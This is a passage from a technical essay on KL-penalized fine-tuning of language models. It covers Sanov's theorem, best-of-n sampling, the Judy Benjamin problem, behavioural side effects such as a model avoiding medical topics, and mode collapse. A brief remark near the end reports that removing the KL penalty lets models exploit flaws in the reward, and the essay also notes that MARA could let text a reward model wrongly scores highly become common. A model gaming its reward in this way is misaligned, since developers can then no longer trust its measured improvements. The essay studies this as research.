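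$$\Pr(P\in S) \approx \exp\Big(-n\min_{P\in S}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\Big).$$

*Sanov's Theorem* (Weissman, Diamandis and colleagues, 2018) proves bounds on the error of the approximation. For a six-sided die, the approximation is off by a factor of at most $(n+1)^5$ in either direction, provided the minimum is over shares that $n$ rolls can produce.

The observed shares come first in this formula and the die's own probabilities second. The counting argument therefore requires $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, the direction that KL penalties use.

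For an average of 4.5, the distribution with minimum relative entropy is the exponential tilt of the fair die, in which each extra pip multiplies a face's probability by about 1.45. Its relative entropy from the fair die is 0.178 nats. For 100 rolls, the theorem's exponential estimate is $e^{-17.8}$, or about 20 in a billion. The actual probability is closer to 1.5 in a billion, because the theorem leaves out factors that change more slowly than exponentially.

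### What each roll looks like

Sanov's theorem describes the rolls as a group, while the related conditional limit theorem (known in physics as the Gibbs conditioning principle) describes a single roll. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) proves a version for this kind of die. Given that $n$ independent rolls averaged 4.5, the distribution of the first roll approaches the tilt with mean 4.5 as $n$ grows.

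Small cases are easy to work out exactly. Two rolls that average 4.5 must add up to 9, so the first roll is a 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. With more rolls, the conditional distribution approaches the tilt quite quickly:

| First roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 rolls averaging 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
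| 4 rolls averaging 4.5 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 rolls averaging 4.5 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The proof replaces the fair die with a loaded one whose probabilities are the tilt. This multiplies the probability of every sequence by a factor that depends only on the sum of the rolls. Once we fix the sum, the factor is the same for every sequence and cancels, so the two dice have the same conditional distribution. The loaded die's expected average is 4.5, so when $n$ is large, conditioning on that average barely changes the first roll's probabilities from those of the loaded die.

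In the limit, requiring an average of exactly 4.5 gives the same result as requiring at least 4.5, since nearly all the ways to exceed 4.5 exceed it only slightly. Exact averages can behave strangely for other sets of numbers. If the possible values were 0, π and 5, an average of exactly π would require a π on every roll. The theorem also requires a tilt that has the required average, and for some heavy-tailed quantities no such tilt exists. *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) extends the result from averages to any convex set of distributions, which covers cases where developers set several requirements at once.

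### From dice to responses

A whole response corresponds to a roll. Suppose a developer samples many responses to one prompt from the reference model, and their average reward is unusually high. Each response in that batch then looks like a draw from the exponential tilt with the same average. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a large batch that averages 1.06 instead of the usual 0.5 will contain them in proportions of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. A batch of 50 averages that high less than once in 2 million attempts.

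The theorem requires the responses to be independent of one another, which is easy to guarantee here because the developer draws each one separately. The tokens within a response can depend on one another in any way, and the reward can depend on the tokens in any way.

Instead of waiting for a lucky batch, developers can select responses. The simplest way is best-of-$n$, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. It needs no training and works even when the developer cannot see the model's probabilities. How close does best-of-$n$ come to the tilt?

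### The cost of best-of-n

First we need its relative entropy from the reference model. Give each response a percentile $u$, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. If rewards vary continuously and never tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary response, and the highest of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. Under that density the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the relative entropy is

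$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(nu^{n-1})\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 2$ this is 0.19 nats, and for $n = 16$ it is about 1.8. It grows so slowly with $n$ that best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful language.

This formula is in general only an upper bound, though several groups treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that equality holds when the reward has a continuous distribution and no two responses share a score. Real models produce discrete text, and the bound can be loose when a few responses have much of the probability. In the three-response example, best-of-16 has a relative entropy of 1.62 nats. As $n$ grows, the model approaches always giving the best response, so the relative entropy cannot exceed log 10,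 or 2.30 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. A developer who plots reward against the formula may therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved the model.

The relative entropy of the same procedure is much larger in the forward direction. For continuous rewards it is $n - 1 - \log n$, which is 12.2 nats at $n = 16$. Best-of-16 hardly ever returns a response from the lower half of the reference model's range, which makes the forward relative entropy large.

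If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt raises the average reward by $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Best-of-16 raises it by $1.77\sigma$ at a KL of 1.84 nats. The tilt would gain $1.92\sigma$ at the same KL, or match best-of-16's gain with 1.56 nats, so best-of-n is slightly less efficient by this measure. Mroueh proves that when the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ is an upper bound on the gain from any method, including better training algorithms.

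### When best-of-n becomes the tilt

Yang and colleagues asked whether the remaining gap disappears for long responses. To simplify the problem, they assumed that the reference model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For a response of $m$ tokens with a KL budget of $\delta$ nats per token, they set $n = e^{m\delta}$. This makes $\log n$ equal to the whole budget, so best-of-n cannot exceed it.

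Sanov's theorem implies that a response whose tokens have shares $P$ turns up with probability about $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$, where $Q$ is now the reference distribution of a single token. Among $e^{m\delta}$ responses, we should therefore expect to find shares with relative entropy up to about $\delta$, and hardly any beyond it. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward within that range, so the shares of that response are close to those of the KL-optimal model. Yang and colleagues prove that the relative entropy between best-of-n and the optimal model, divided by $m$, goes to zero as $m$ grows.

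Yang and colleagues use a running example with three tokens, whose reference probabilities are 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2. The reward of a token is the log of its probability under a second distribution, (2/3, 1/9, 2/9), so the first token has the highest reward. With a relative-entropy budget of 0.11 nats per token, the optimal probabilities are about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. For 10-token responses, the $n$ in best-of-$n$ is $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, and they describe the average token shares under best-of-3 as remarkably close to the optimum.

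That seems too optimistic for responses this short. By the relative-entropy formula, best-of-3 is at most 0.43 nats from the reference over the whole response, while the optimal model is 1.1 nats from it. Under a normal approximation, the average shares for best-of-3 are roughly 0.29, 0.21 and 0.50, only about halfway from the reference to the optimum.

Best-of-n also makes the tokens in a response depend on each other, which they don't in the optimal model. In a smaller example with the same reference probabilities, Yang and colleagues pick the better of two responses of two tokens each. The top-scoring token appears in each position 33% of the time, but it appears in both positions in only 7.8% of responses. If the positions were independent, that figure would be 11.2%. The theorem allows for such dependence because it concerns the gap per token, so the total gap over a response may keep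 growing as long as it grows more slowly than the response's length.

A more practical difficulty is the size of $n$. At 0.11 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would require $e^{110}$, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷, candidates. Developers who use best-of-16 on long responses are far from this regime. If many roughly independent tokens contribute to the reward, the reward is close to normally distributed, so the comparison above (1.84 nats against 1.56) is probably a better guide to what they get. Mroueh also bounds the gap at finite $n$ for rewards between $-M$ and $M$, but this bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. It contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and another that grows roughly as $e^{2M/\beta}$. The tilt's relative entropy, which here equals $\log n$, can never exceed $2M/\beta$, so the second factor is at least about as large as $n$.

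### Models with memory

Each word a language model chooses depends on the words before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The reward is a sum over pairs of neighboring states, so it can penalize a word that repeats the one before it. With $n = e^{m\delta}$ as before, the gap per token between best-of-n and the KL-optimal model again goes to zero.

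*Conditional limit theorems under Markov conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) shows that independent draws, when conditioned on an unusual average over neighboring pairs, behave like a Markov chain. Of the chains that meet the requirement, this is the one closest to the original process in relative entropy. So the minimum-relative-entropy change may introduce memory even when the reference process has none.

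The Markov result formally covers modern language models, because the state can be defined as everything in the model's context window. But the theorem holds in the limit where the response grows infinitely long while the number of states stays fixed. A context window of thousands of tokens has an astronomical number of states, and a real response never visits the same one twice, so the limit would set in only for text far longer than anyone generates. The theorem also requires the reward to be a sum of local terms, as a penalty for repetition is. The correctness of a proof doesn't meet this requirement, since a single wrong step can make the rest worthless. Balasundaram and Rameshwar list weaker conditions on memory as an open problem.

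### The exact condition at length one

For a single draw from the model, there is a complete answer. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by $nF(r)^{n-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the share of reference responses that score no higher than $r$. The tilt multiplies it by $e^{\lambda r}/Z$, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The two agree for every response only if $(n-1)\log F(r)$ equals $\lambda r$ plus a constant. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when rewards are distinct, this happens if and only if

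$$F(r) = \exp\left(\frac{\lambda}{n-1}(r-b)\right)\quad\text{for } r\le b,$$

where $b$ is the highest possible reward. In other words, the shortfall from the best possible score must follow an exponential distribution. Most responses are then fairly good, and worse ones become steadily rarer.

Discrete outputs can satisfy this only approximately, but the error may be tiny. For $d$ equally likely outputs and a reward of the right shape, the error is about $\frac{n}{8(n-2)d^2}$ nats. With $n = 10$ and $d = 100$, that is less than 0.00002 nats.

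This may explain why Yang and colleagues found such small gaps. They drew reference models and rewards at random, and the gaps stayed below 0.01 nats for all $n$ up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 outputs. With fewer than 10 outputs, the gaps stayed below 0.5. Their reward is the log of a random probability. If they generated those probabilities by rescaling uniform random numbers, the reward would have almost exactly the exponential shape that makes the two methods agree. Other rewards might give much larger gaps.

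For any continuous distribution of rewards, best-of-n is an exponential tilt by the logarithm of the response's percentile $F$ instead of by the reward itself, since $F^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log F}$. It is the least change from the reference model that reaches a certain average log percentile. Whether best-of-n is "optimal" therefore depends on whether the developers' scores contain meaningful information beyond the order of the responses. If the reward model ranks responses well but its scale is arbitrary, it may be better to tilt by the percentile.

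Developers who do want to tilt by the reward itself can use soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $n$ grows with $\beta$ fixed, this converges to the tilt whenever the tilt exists, however the tokens depend on one another. With a finite $n$, soft best-of-n gives somewhat less reward than the tilt, but Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that its relative entropy from the reference model never exceeds the tilt's.

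### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues give a shorter derivation of the tilt. Bayes's rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. If we treat the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, the posterior is the tilt. Training is a form of variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. Up to a factor of $\beta$, the KL-penalized objective is a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence.

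The "evidence" could be that an editor accepted the response. Suppose the editor reads each response from the reference model and accepts it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the editor accepts the worst response 14% of the time, the middle one 37% of the time and the best one always. About 29% of the reference model's output is accepted, in proportions of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which are exactly the probabilities of the tilt. This result doesn't require taking a limit, and it holds for responses of any length.

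Korbak and colleagues value this view mainly because it separates two decisions. Developers first choose the distribution they want, then choose a way to approximate it, such as training or filtering. A bad outcome can come from either step. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term makes the usual reinforcement learning recipe work, since other methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

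They acknowledge that their account does not explain why the average reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the relative entropy. The tilt does predict this when rewards are close to normally distributed, because the average reward then rises by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as $\beta$, which is a more serious weakness than it may sound.

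### Does a reward count as evidence?

A likelihood has a definite strength. If a medical test is twice as likely to come back positive for sick patients as for healthy ones, that factor of two is a fact about the test. When a reward is treated as a likelihood, however, someone chooses its strength by setting $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived a second time from an independent source.

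The interpretation is still natural in some cases. Suppose a program checks answers to arithmetic problems and gives a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the imaginary editor accepts every correct answer and about one in 22,000 incorrect ones. As $\beta$ shrinks toward 0, the posterior approaches the reference model's distribution over correct answers, which is ordinary conditioning on the answer being correct. The interpretation is artificial for a seven-point rating of a summary's quality, because nothing in the rating makes a 6 exactly $e$ times as credible as a 5, and we imagine an editor only because the formula requires one.

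Reward models fitted to human comparisons fall somewhere in between. Developers usually fit them so that the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. The rewards therefore define a likelihood, but only of a person's choice between two responses. It doesn't follow that a response should become more probable by the same factor.

### Luck and intention

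The large-deviations argument has a related problem. In the die example, someone learns that the rolls averaged 4.5 and wants to know what probably happened. A developer who sets a target is deciding that the new model should do better, without having observed an unusually good batch from the reference model. The conditional limit theorem describes what probably happened given an observation, so it doesn't determine which model the developer should choose.

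The theorem also doesn't predict what training will do. Gradient-based training adjusts weights that all responses share, so it can easily change the relative odds of two responses with the same reward, which the tilt never does. Only the KL penalty pushes training toward the tilt, and even with the penalty, training may stop well short of it. The minimum-relative-entropy change is the one to expect from selection among the reference model's outputs, whether by luck, by an editor or by soft best-of-n with many samples.

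I think there is still a real case for calling the tilt conservative. Suppose a developer trusts the reference model and would be happy to deploy it behind a filter that lets better responses through more often. A model at the tilt behaves exactly like that filtered system, without generating responses that get thrown away. This argument does not require the target to be evidence or the tokens to be independent, because the developer draws whole responses and filters each one. The theorems on long sequences matter less to this argument than they may seem to, since they mainly explain why a crude method like best-of-n does nearly as well as the optimum.

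A change that is conservative in this sense is unsurprising, but it can still matter a great deal. The model discussed earlier chooses between "big" and "large" at 20 places in each answer, and gives a seriously harmful response once in 10,000 times. In a batch of 100 responses, the chance that every answer uses "large" throughout is $2^{-2000}$, while the chance that at least one response is seriously harmful is about 1%. Relative entropy likewise ranks the batch with a harmful response as the smaller change. That ranking is correct if the question is what the reference model might do by luck, but most developers would much rather have the batch that always uses "large".

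The filter also favors traits that tend to accompany high reward. If the reference model's most accurate summaries are usually its longest, an editor who looks only at accuracy will pass more long summaries, and a model trained to match the tilted distribution will write longer ones, even though length isn't part of the reward.

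## Why does the smallest change sometimes alter behavior that nobody asked to change?

A reward for accuracy can lengthen summaries because accuracy and length are correlated in the reference model. Relative entropy itself causes other side effects, even without such a correlation. The best-known example is a puzzle about belief.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) uses an example based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol gets lost during war games. Half of the area is Blue territory, her own side's, and half is Red. Each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. An officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4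 that she is in its headquarters area. Then the radio goes dead. The problem is to determine how likely she should now think it is that she is in Blue territory.

Most people say 1/2, because the message seems to be only about where in Red territory she would be. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) reports that van Fraassen's audiences overwhelmingly gave this answer. Minimum relative entropy gives 0.533.

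The chain rule shows why. Let $r$ be the new probability of Red. Nothing in the message affects the odds within Blue, so the relative entropy of the new beliefs from the old ones is

$$r\log\frac{r}{1/2} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1/2} + r\,d,$$

where $d$ is the relative entropy of the change within Red:

$$d = \mathrm{KL}(3/4\,\|\,1/2) = \tfrac34\log\tfrac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac14\log\tfrac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.131.$$

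Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $\log\frac{r}{1-r} = -d$. The odds of Red therefore fall from 1 to $e^{-0.131}$, or 0.877, and the probability of Blue rises to 0.533.

The term $r\,d$ causes the shift. The change within Red has a relative entropy of $d$ nats, which is weighted by Red's new probability, so making Red slightly less likely reduces the total. The reduction is tiny, from 0.0654 nats if Blue stays at 0.5 to 0.0633 at the minimum.

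A more extreme message has a larger effect. If the officer says 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue rises to 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as his figure approaches 1. Any figure except 1/2 makes Blue more likely, including figures that favor the Second Company area. Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seems to "indulge in wishful thinking" as the danger grows.

The forward direction leaves Blue at 0.5. It weights the penalty for the change within Red by Red's old probability, which is fixed, so making Red less likely would not reduce that penalty. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all and that a particular distance function supports their solution. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, describes their position as minimizing the inverse KL divergence, which is the forward direction.

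The forward direction also has a side effect: it can make length depend on tone. In the earlier example of a request for 70% formal and 70% short answers, it makes 73% of formal answers short but only 62% of informal ones, while the reverse direction keeps tone and length independent.

No f-divergence avoids both side effects. The probability of Red stays the same for every possible message only if $t f'(t)$ has the form $a + bt$, where $t$ is the ratio of new to old probability. This gives $f(t) = -\log t$, the forward direction, apart from terms that don't matter. Keeping independent traits independent requires $f(t) = t\log t$, as in the argument from axioms.

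### Should Judy change her mind?

P. M. Williams gave the best reply in defense of minimum relative entropy, which van Fraassen added in a footnote. Suppose the officer's figure is exactly 1. Judy then knows that she is not in the Red Second Company area, and ordinary conditioning on that fact raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3. If her answer should vary continuously with the officer's figure, it can't stay at 1/2 for every figure below 1 and then jump to 2/3. Minimum relative entropy gives the same answer as conditioning when the figure is 1, while the forward direction's answer stays at 1/2 however close the figure gets to 1.

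Grove and Halpern reject the inference from the officer's figure to that fact. They treat the message as a true statement about the officer's beliefs, and let Judy condition on it in a larger model that includes his possible beliefs. She starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways he could divide his confidence among the four quarters. She assumes he always reports his probability for the headquarters area given Red, and she trusts him enough to adopt the average of the beliefs he might hold. In this model, his figure for the headquarters area is independent of his confidence in Blue, so her probability of Blue stays at 1/2 whatever he reports.

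They read a report of 1 as "within some tiny margin of 1", and the result depends on which probability the margin applies to. McCutcheon's *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* works through two readings in their model. If Judy learns that the officer's probability for the Second Company area is at most $\varepsilon$, her probability of Blue approaches 2/3 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If she learns that his probability for the headquarters area given Red is at least $1-\varepsilon$, her probability of Blue approaches 1/2. The first report is more common when the officer is nearly sure of Blue, because he then gives every part of Red a low probability.

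McCutcheon finds the uniform distribution extremely unrealistic. It makes the officer's confidence in Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, although the officer might well have strong evidence that she is in Red. McCutcheon thinks the right answer in the limiting case is between 1/2 and 2/3, and that the story has too little detail to determine it exactly.

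A stronger objection doesn't depend on a particular model of the officer. If Judy knows that he is about to report some figure, she already knows that minimum relative entropy will either raise her probability of Blue or leave it unchanged. Grove and Halpern ask whether she should then raise it before hearing the message. With ordinary conditioning, a person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, so if some messages would raise it, others must lower it. According to Grünwald and Halpern, Seidenfeld strengthened a 1971 result by Friedman and Shimony in 1986, showing that no larger model makes conditioning agree with minimum relative entropy in this problem.

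Grünwald and Halpern also asked when any shortcut gives the same result as conditioning in a full model. In one example, two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will die, and *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. The jailer names *b*. If *a* simply rules out *b*'s survival, his estimate of his own chance of death falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It would have fallen by the same amount if the jailer had named *c*, so asking seems to help him whatever the answer.

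The shortcut is correct only if the jailer was equally likely to name *b* in every case that the answer leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. The jailer has to name *b* if *c* is the survivor, but he can name either *b* or *c* if *a* is. The shortcut therefore works for the answer "*b*" only if he always names *b* when *a* is the survivor, and then the answer "*c*" would mean that *a* is certain to die. In a drug trial, the condition holds if patients drop out at a rate unrelated to how the drug affected them, so that the remaining patients are representative.

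Jeffrey's rule requires a similar condition. If a report assigns new probabilities to several non-overlapping groups of outcomes, the chance of receiving that report must be the same for every outcome within a group. Grünwald and Halpern found no comparable condition for minimum relative entropy. They considered reports about two overlapping events, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of wind. When only two such reports are possible, minimum relative entropy agrees with conditioning only if, for each report, adjusting for one event already gives the reported probability of the other. A randomly chosen report has this property with probability zero.

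Minimum relative entropy still has defenders. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the story supports it and that its opponents misapply assumptions about independence. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, explains Judy's shift as "epistemic charity", meaning that she assumes the officer's report leaves out no relevant information.

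Vasudevan's defense is hard to apply to training. A developer who asks for a conservative change is worried about everything the request leaves out, and an update that treats the request as complete doesn't address that worry. The objections from Seidenfeld and from Grünwald and Halpern are also weaker for training, because there is nothing to infer. But the probabilities still shift, whether or not the shift makes sense as an inference, and in a model that shift is a change in behavior.

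### A model that avoids the subject

Suppose people ask a model for ideas for the new year, and 20% of its replies bring up a medical topic, such as fasting or a supplement. Half of those replies include a warning. The developers want the smallest change that puts a warning in three quarters of the replies that bring up a medical topic.

Medical topics now have the role of Red territory. The minimal change multiplies the odds of raising one by 0.877, so the share of replies that do so falls from 20% to 18%. This may not matter much, but the effect is far larger when warnings are rare to begin with:

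| Medical replies with a warning, before | Factor on the odds of a medical topic | Replies that raise a medical topic, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 18.0% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 11.0% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1.4% |

In the third row, medical replies with a warning rise from 1% of all replies to 3.3%, while those without one fall from 19% to 1.1%. The developers wanted more warnings, but the new model meets the requirement mostly by giving fewer medical replies, which nobody asked for.

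The developers can prevent this by also requiring that 20% of replies raise a medical topic. The request then fixes the shares of all three kinds of reply, and Jeffrey's rule gives the minimal change. In the third row, the extra requirement increases the relative entropy from 0.18 to 0.34 nats. But the developers would have to think of this requirement in advance, along with a similar one for every other subject that a new rule might make the model avoid.

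The side effect also depends on how the developers turn the request into a reward. The minimal change corresponds to a reward of 1/4 for a medical reply with a warning, −3/4 for a medical reply without one and 0 for any other reply. A developer might more naturally penalize only medical replies that lack a warning, or give a bonus only to those that have one. Starting from the first row, suppose either reward is just strong enough that 3/4 of medical replies include a warning. The penalty then lowers the share of medical replies to 14.3%, while the bonus raises it to 33.3%. All three rewards produce exponential tilts, and each tilt is the smallest change that reaches its own average reward, but only the tilt from the 1/4 and −3/4 reward is the smallest change that meets the stated requirement.

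### Where the topic comes from

None of this happens if the user brings up the medical topic. Training takes its prompts from a fixed collection, and the model can't make medical prompts rarer by answering them differently. The average relative entropy over prompts is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$. These weights are constants, like the old probability of Red in the forward direction. The minimal change adds warnings to answers about health and leaves the answers to other prompts alone.

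The same effect occurs within generated text, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. Sequence-level KL weights each position by how often the new model reaches it, so the total can be reduced by making the positions with high KL less likely to be reached. If raising a subject requires changes that add 3 nats of KL over the rest of the reply, the minimal change divides the odds of raising that subject by $e^3$, or about 20. Small changes add up over a long reply, so even a modest requirement on each sentence can make the model much less likely to raise a subject at all.

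Developers could remove this incentive by measuring the per-token KL on text that the reference model wrote, since the weights would then be constants again. But the new model could then behave very differently in situations that the reference model rarely reaches, with almost no increase in the penalty.

### Small differences in reward

The minimal change can also narrow the range of a model's answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain this with a formula for the odds between two responses. In the exponential tilt $\pi^*$, the normalizing constant cancels and leaves

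$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

Suppose a reference model is equally likely to write either of two poems, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, the tilt makes the higher-scoring poem about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is about $3\times10^{43}$.

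Few people would notice the difference in quality between two such poems, and the reward model may have the order wrong. A large $\beta$ would keep both, but it would also keep more of the bad poems. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' small simulations, the better of two good answers had a reward of 1 and the other 0.75, but the reference distribution made the better one about 6.7 times less likely. The formula gives them equal probability at $\beta = 0.132$, and in the simulation the more likely answer switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Below about 0.06, the better answer is more than 10 times as likely as the other.

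The claim that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse also has some support. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalized optimum gives nonzero probability to every action that the reference does. But this doesn't guarantee much variety. The second poem still has a positive probability at $\beta = 0.001$, but it is so small that nobody would ever see the model write it.

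### Equally good answers

Two responses with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other at every $\beta$. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Suppose a model finds a standard proof 30% of the time, an unusual proof 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probabilities of the two proofs approach 97% and 3%.

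GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because the unusual proof never becomes as common as the standard one. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a training method of the same name, similarly objects that KL-penalized training neglects rare but correct lines of reasoning. This is a weaker objection to the minimal change than the one about small reward gaps. The unusual proof has become three times as common, and the odds between the two proofs are the same as before. Preserving those odds is part of what the minimal change is supposed to do, though it may disappoint someone who wants to discover new proofs.

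Trained models often lose more variety than this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that training with automatic checkers often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They argue that the usual objectives, with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty, lack a mechanism for retaining knowledge, and they recommend other f-divergences.

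The ideal tilt cannot produce that pattern. With rewards of 0 and 1, it never lowers the probability of a correct answer to any problem, so the chance of at least one success can't fall, however many attempts are made. The loss must come from training that doesn't reach the optimum, perhaps because improving on some problems makes the model worse at others. Another penalty might still help in practice, but the pattern is not evidence that the minimum-relative-entropy model itself has lost those answers.

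An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this distinction. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave the same reward for either number in the right format. Under the formula, the odds between 1 and 2 should stay the same as in the original model. But across a range of values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already picked more often.

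Their title says KL-penalized training is "designed" to collapse, but in this experiment the models collapsed further than the design implies. Chance is a plausible reason. When both answers have the same reward, only the penalty keeps their relative odds from drifting, and the penalty is weak when $\beta$ is small. An answer that happens to appear more often in early batches gets reinforced more often.

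*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing average reward. A KL penalty counteracts that pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. Without a KL penalty, training then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Adding the penalty gives a compromise between those proportions and the reference model's.

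### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the tilt itself has more variety. The developers choose a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, the one most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, $z$. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

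The second term gives a bonus to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. It cancels the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the tilt, so all good responses end up equally likely. For the two proofs with $\beta = 0.1$, the unusual one gets a bonus of $0.1\ln 30$, or 0.34, which brings each proof's probability to about 50%. Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

In the experiment with random numbers, many of the MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format. Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model and counted the distinct kinds of answer in ten replies to a creative prompt. The average was 4.0 before training, 3.9 or 4.0 after two standard methods, and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary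 training had hardly reduced variety on this measure. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with every method, including MARA. However, MARA earned higher scores from a separate reward model on the test prompts.

They also tested MARA on a model that designs drug molecules. On one task, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 with the same limit of 10,000 evaluations. But a measure of broader structural variety fell from 67 to 59, so the additional molecules do not indicate wider exploration.

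MARA is a less conservative change than the ordinary tilt, since moving the two proofs to equal shares takes about 2.2 nats, compared with 1.2 for the tilt. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that MARA can be interpreted as reducing the KL penalty for high-reward responses. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to some strange text, that text's low probability under the reference model no longer keeps it rare. And because MARA gives every good response equal probability, an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings would get a thousand times the share of an idea with only one.

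*SAGE* takes a less drastic approach and adjusts the reference distribution at points where several lines of reasoning look plausible, to encourage the less common ones. According to a summary of *SAGE*, removing the KL penalty altogether can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward.

### What the forward direction does in practice

People often expect a forward KL penalty to preserve variety, because the forward direction is infinite if the new model loses any response that the reference model could give. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum. When some response that the reference model can produce has the highest reward, the optimum is

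$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their original odds, so the forward direction doesn't help the unusual proof catch up either.

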